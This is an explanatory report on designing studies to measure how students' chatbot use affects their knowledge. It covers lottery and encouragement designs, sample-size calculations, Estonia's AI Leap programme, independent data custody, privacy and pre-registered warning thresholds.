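A new sample each year would show the trend, but not whether small losses of knowledge add up as a student moves through school. The office should also follow some students from about age 12 to 18. If it lost touch with 5% of them each year, 77% would remain after five years, and those who had left might be the students who struggled most at school. School registers could help it find students who had moved.

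Taking a test is retrieval practice, so students who are tested repeatedly may come to know slightly more than their classmates. Comparing them each year with classmates taking the test for the first time would show how large this effect is.

The office would also have to measure chatbot use. Questionnaires and account records are each incomplete, so it could ask every student about particular tasks, such as drafting an essay, and collect usage records from a smaller group who agreed to share them. Researchers need only the average use in each group to estimate an effect from a lottery, so they could use a list experiment, which hides each student's answer. A sample of tens of thousands would make up for much of the method's imprecision.

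### Why a control group without chatbots is hard to keep

Most students already have chatbots, so a lottery that gave them to half the students and kept them from the rest would be hard to run. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026), an article in an Estonian teachers' newspaper, cites an early 2024 survey in which 90% of upper-secondary students had used AI for learning. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education, describes a spring 2026 survey by the think tank ThinkYoung in which 79% of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries had used AI for homework or assignments.

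A school can keep chatbots out of its classrooms, but it can't stop students from using them at home. Researchers could recruit families willing to go without chatbots for years, but those families would be unusual, and some of their children would probably use a friend's phone. Researchers can still use a lottery to vary when students get a particular tool, how much they use chatbots, or how the chatbots respond when students ask for an answer.

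| What the lottery decides | What the comparison estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When a school gets its own chatbot | Effect of adding that tool to whatever students already use | No comparison group once every school has it |
| Who receives encouragement to use chatbots more or less | Effect of use on students who change their habits because of it | Use may change only a little |
| Whether the school's chatbot gives direct answers | Effect of getting answers from that chatbot | Students can open another one |

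### Giving schools a chatbot at different times

A staggered rollout is the easiest lottery to defend, because every school eventually gets the tool and a country can rarely train all its teachers at once. *Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity*, a registered plan for a trial in middle schools, uses this design. Some schools were to receive an AI tool in February or March 2026 and use it in class for 15 to 60 minutes a week over three months. The others were to receive it in September, after the final data collection.

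Teachers in the early schools also received extensive training, so the comparison estimates the combined effect of the tool and the training. Pupils in the waiting schools could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so if the early schools did no better, the tool might have been useless, or it might have been no better than those chatbots.

*The effect of AI-enhanced instruction on students' learning* (Azmat and Lobut, 2025) describes a planned trial in which the control group uses a version of the same maths and French app without the AI. This keeps the effect of extra practice from being mistaken for an effect of AI, and students who have been given something useful are less likely to drop out of the trial. A national rollout could likewise give schools that are waiting for the AI a version without it.

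Three months is too short for a population study, and a rollout can last for years only if the government is willing to make some schools wait that long. The wait is harder to defend if the early results are good.

### Encouraging students to use chatbots more or less

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly encourage some people to do something that everyone remains free to do. Half the schools might offer prizes for homework done without a chatbot, while the other half carried on as usual. Researchers would then compare all the students in the two groups, including those who ignored the encouragement. If average use differed by 20 percentage points and average scores by 0.04 SD, the estimated effect of use would be:

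0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.2 SD

Researchers make the same correction when students in a trial ignore their assignment, and here too the result applies only to students who changed their habits. The correction also assumes that the encouragement affects scores only through chatbot use. This assumption would fail if a course discouraged chatbot use and also taught students to plan their revision, so the comparison schools should get the same lesson on revision. Some students might react to a warning by using chatbots more, which would also bias the estimate.

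It matters whether a study encourages students to use chatbots more or less. Where 90% of students already use chatbots, encouragement to start can raise that share by at most 10 percentage points, but encouragement to stop could lower it by much more. Encouragement to start affects students who don't yet use chatbots, while encouragement to stop mostly affects those who do. Pushing 12-year-olds towards ordinary chatbots would be hard to justify while several trials suggest these can reduce learning. Asking them to use chatbots less is easier to defend, although they would lose out if chatbots turned out to help.

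A trial with teachers shows how hard it is to maintain such a difference. In *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds education trials, studied 464 primary teachers in 108 schools. One group was encouraged to plan lessons with an AI tool called Aila. The other was told not to use Aila but could use any other AI. In the first group, 81% used Aila at least once, but use declined over the ten-week trial. In a programme that lasted years, schools would probably have to renew the encouragement every term.

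Encouragement could also target how students use chatbots. In the ThinkYoung survey that Park describes, 36% of students without guidance from a teacher had AI do their assignments, compared with 18% of those with guidance. If guidance caused that difference, giving it to half the schools by lottery would reduce this outsourcing by nearly as much as the prizes were supposed to change use. But students who get guidance may differ in other ways, so a small trial should first test whether guidance has this effect.

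### Limiting direct answers

A school that provides its own chatbot can set it to withhold direct answers. Researchers could use a lottery to decide which schools turn this setting on, much as Bastani and colleagues did on a small scale with GPT Tutor and GPT Base. The result would help a government decide what to require of school chatbots, but it would not show whether students would know more without a chatbot.

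If half the students switched to an ordinary chatbot whenever the school's version withheld an answer, the measured effect might shrink by about half. A developer could apply the same limit to students' private accounts, but it would need to know which accounts belonged to students in the chosen schools, and it couldn't limit a rival's chatbot.

Three randomised trials planned for spring and summer 2027 will test versions of this idea in England. The Education Endowment Foundation announced them on 27 November 2026 in *EEF launches three landmark studies*.

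| Trial | What it compares | When pupils take the test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths homework, age 13 to 14 | Gemini's guided mode v usual homework support | In class, after a six-week programme | Up to 51 |
| Science revision, age 14 to 15 | Guided AI v standard AI v no AI | 1 to 2 weeks after a revision session | Up to 63 |
| Biology, age 13 to 14 | With v without AI tools | Around 3 weeks later | Up to 20 |

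The science trial is particularly useful because it includes both kinds of chatbot and a group without AI. A school can arrange that for one revision session but not for five years. These trials should provide a good deal of evidence about single topics, but none has a follow-up test planned for several months later.

Testing the effect of encouraging students to use chatbots less would come closest to answering the long-run question that parents and governments have. Researchers could also use a second, separate lottery to vary the answer setting in the same schools. Each comparison would use every school, so the second would need no extra schools unless the effect of one change depended heavily on the other.

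### The number of schools

The difficulty with encouragement is that small changes in use produce very small differences in scores. When a lottery assigns whole schools, half to each group, the number of schools required is:

J = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ρ × (1 − B) + (1 − ρ) × (1 − W) ÷ n] ÷ d²

J is the total number of schools, n is the number of students tested in each, and d is the difference to be detected, in SD. The share of the variance in scores that lies between schools is ρ. Earlier scores explain a share B of the variance between schools and a share W of the variance within them. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists.

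Suppose encouragement raises use from 60% to 80%, and use changes a student's score by 0.2 SD. Then d is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With 50 students per school, 15% of the variance between schools and no earlier scores:

J = 31.36 × (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 50) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 3,300 schools

That means testing about 165,000 students. Earlier scores help a great deal, because they account for differences that existed before the encouragement began. If they explain 80% of the variance between schools and half of that within them:

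J = 31.36 × (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 750 schools

The calculation is the same if encouragement lowers use by 20 points. The size of the change in use matters enormously:

| Change in use | Difference in scores | Schools without earlier scores | Schools with earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.02 SD | 13,100 | 3,000 |
| 20 points | 0.04 SD | 3,300 | 750 |
| 30 points | 0.06 SD | 1,450 | 340 |

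If the encouragement changes chatbot use by half as much, the study needs four times as many schools. Researchers should therefore spend money on making the encouragement work before paying to test more students. Testing 200 students per school instead of 50 would only reduce the number of schools needed from 750 to about 630, because students in the same school share teachers and encouragement.

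Assigning individual students by lottery within each school would be far cheaper, because differences between schools would cancel out and about 8,300 students in fewer than 170 schools would be enough. But classmates could share chatbots or copy from each other, and the comparison would miss any effect of chatbots on how schools teach. A country could run both lotteries, using the individual one for an early answer and the school one for a more complete answer.

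The effect of 0.2 SD is an assumption. If chatbot use changed scores by only 0.05 SD in the first year, the design would need about 12,000 schools rather than 750. If the losses or gains added up to 0.2 SD after four years, 750 schools would be enough by then, provided the encouragement still changed use by 20 points.

### Estonia's AI Leap

The closest real example is AI Leap, a national programme that Estonia launched in 2025. It gives upper-secondary students a chatbot and trains teachers. As part of the programme, OpenAI and its partners are studying the effects on nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18.

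The student app, Iti, runs on ChatGPT, but the University of Tartu and OpenAI designed it to lead students towards an answer. In an example from Apolitical, a website for public servants, a student asks for an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes it, but the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Developers test the app against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it asks students to explain their reasoning.

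The start was slower than planned. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), from the EU's education information network, gave 1 September 2025 as the start of the pilot, beginning with teacher training. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that, before the app reached schools, students did not want to use it and the law did not allow it. Parliament changed the law in December, and students got access in late January 2026.

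Estonian students got the app at about the same time. The programme is voluntary for schools, as Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* notes, but nearly all upper-secondary schools joined. Estonia chose national coverage to give every student the same access, which is fair but leaves no group of similar schools without the app. OpenAI and Apolitical both call the study a randomised trial, but neither explains what is assigned at random. Because access is open to everyone, the study could compare versions of the app or kinds of support, but it could not compare students who have the app with students who never had it.

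By March 2026, 7,700 of the 20,000 students had activated their accounts, and just under half of those, about 19% of all students, used the app each week. If weekly use changed scores by 0.2 SD and the app affected nobody else, the average across all students would change by about 0.04 SD, the same small difference as in the example above.

Estonia could not detect an effect that small by comparing schools. With 154 schools, about 130 students in each and earlier scores as informative as before, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 0.08 SD. To produce a difference that large, weekly use would have to change scores by more than 0.4 SD. Randomly assigning individual students would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 0.03 SD if all 20,000 took the test. If the Estonian researchers assigned versions of the app to individual students, the trial may be large enough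 to show which version works better.

In *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries*, OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its app "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia. That is close to the number of students with access, most of whom had not activated an account two months earlier. Students' opinions of the app are mixed. Apolitical reports that about 900 students who tried it in autumn 2025 liked being asked questions. But Park reports that 182 students later gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5, and that the share unlikely to recommend it exceeded the share of enthusiasts by 27.5 percentage points. These 182 students may not be typical users.

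The choice of outcomes also limits what Estonia can learn about factual knowledge. The researchers are using chat logs and standardised tests, and following changes in motivation, persistence and study strategies. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian foundation, explains that the app puts more emphasis on learning skills because Estonian schools already focus heavily on knowledge. That aim is sensible, but a student can get better at planning her revision and still know less chemistry. Adding a supervised test of facts from earlier grades would cost little.

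No results on learning had appeared by early November 2026. According to Apolitical's case study, findings were expected before the end of the year, but OpenAI's November report still contained no measured learning outcomes, according to Park.

Estonia missed one chance to create a comparison group but has another. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that the programme expanded to vocational and basic schools in September, but that basic-school pupils, who are younger, do not yet have access to Iti. If the government decides to give it to them, it could choose by lottery which schools go first. These pupils already use AI on a massive scale, according to the programme's director, Ivo Visak, so the comparison would estimate the effect of adding Iti to ordinary chatbots.

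### Who should hold the data

Several organisations in Estonia have more than one role. The University of Tartu helped build the app and is leading its trial, though not necessarily with the same people. OpenAI supplies the model and takes part in the research. Half the programme's money comes from the private sector, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. A disappointing result would therefore be awkward for nearly everyone who has to publish it.

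In a national system, a statistics office or a research institute with no stake in the chatbot should hold the test scores and the key that links them to chatbot records. It should also control the lottery and the secret questions. Outside researchers could check the results by analysing the linked data on its computers, without taking copies away.

Developers would still have to take part, because only they can supply complete account records or change how a chatbot answers. They should also tell researchers when they replace a model, since the new version might explain a change in that spring's scores. But they should have no say in choosing the main measure or in whether the results are published. In the report that Park summarises, OpenAI itself recommends that governments arrange independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto. In May it also committed to sharing the Estonian findings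 publicly. A contract with a publication date would be a stronger guarantee than either statement.

Long studies need more protection than short ones in case a developer changes its priorities or withdraws a product. Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* quotes OpenAI as saying that some of its questions "may take years to answer well." The country should own enough of the data to continue such studies without the developer.

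OpenAI also intends to use the measurement suite it is testing in Estonia to improve its models. That could benefit students, but it makes the suite's scores less useful as independent evidence. If developers adjust a chatbot until automatic graders score its teaching highly, the higher scores may show only that the chatbot has been fitted to the graders. The secret fact questions should therefore never reach the developer.

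Privacy is a harder problem, because the most informative records are conversations with children. A student who asks for help with an essay about her family may reveal who she is even after her name is removed. For most purposes, the office needs to know only how often students use chatbots and for what kinds of task. Software could extract this and delete the text, except for a small sample of chats kept, with permission, to check the software's accuracy. Students should be able to take the test without sharing their chats, because otherwise those with the most private chats may leave the study.

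The foundation behind AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to examine such dangers. The centre's experts identified 12 risks, listed on AI Leap's website, including a leak of students' data, less reliable assessment, and schools without the means to meet their legal duties. The last risk is a good reason to give those duties to a national office instead of to each head teacher. The experts worked from 22 January to 30 June 2026, starting at about the time students received the app. A country starting now could finish the assessment before students receive an app.

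### Registering the analysis

Before the first test, the researchers should publish their main outcome, the groups they will compare and the rules for excluding students. A study this large allows many comparisons. If chatbots had no effect and the researchers made 20 independent comparisons, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked statistically significant. They could then report, for instance, that chatbots harm boys' knowledge of geography, without mentioning the other 19 comparisons.

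A registered plan should also state which students will be counted. Google DeepMind (2026) reports 1,763 students in the trial of its Gemini chatbot in 12 Sierra Leonean schools, compared with the 1,423 mentioned earlier. The difference may have an ordinary explanation, such as pupils missing the final test, and a registered plan lets readers check how the researchers intended to handle such cases. The plan should also set a date for publishing the results, because delaying a bad result for three years can be nearly as effective as hiding it.

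### Results that should count as a warning

Before it sees any scores, the office should decide which results would worry it. These suggested thresholds are for a system with 300 schools in the yearly test and 750 in the encouragement trial.

| Result | What it would mean | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the secret questions fall by 0.1 SD in three years | Students know less, for whatever reason | Look for the cause by subject, age and kind of question |
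| Schools encouraged to limit chatbots score at least 0.03 SD higher | Chatbot use probably lowers knowledge among students who cut back | Warn schools and extend the encouragement |
| Confident wrong answers rise by 5 points while correct answers stay level | More students hold false beliefs | Find the beliefs and teach against them |
| Scores fall only on material from earlier years | Students are forgetting more or revising less | Add review and supervised quizzes |

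Only the second result would be direct evidence of a chatbot effect. If use differs by 20 percentage points, even a 0.03 SD difference in scores implies an effect of 0.15 SD on the students who changed their habits. The same rule should apply in reverse, so if the schools that limited chatbots scored 0.03 SD lower, the office should tell them to lift the limits.

High use, satisfied students and rising homework marks should not count as reassurance. According to Park, OpenAI's own report says that neither high use nor satisfaction is evidence of learning. Even if the encouragement trial found a difference of zero, its margin of error would be about 0.03 SD, so chatbot use could still be raising or lowering scores by up to 0.14 SD among the students who changed their habits. The office should publish that range and keep testing.
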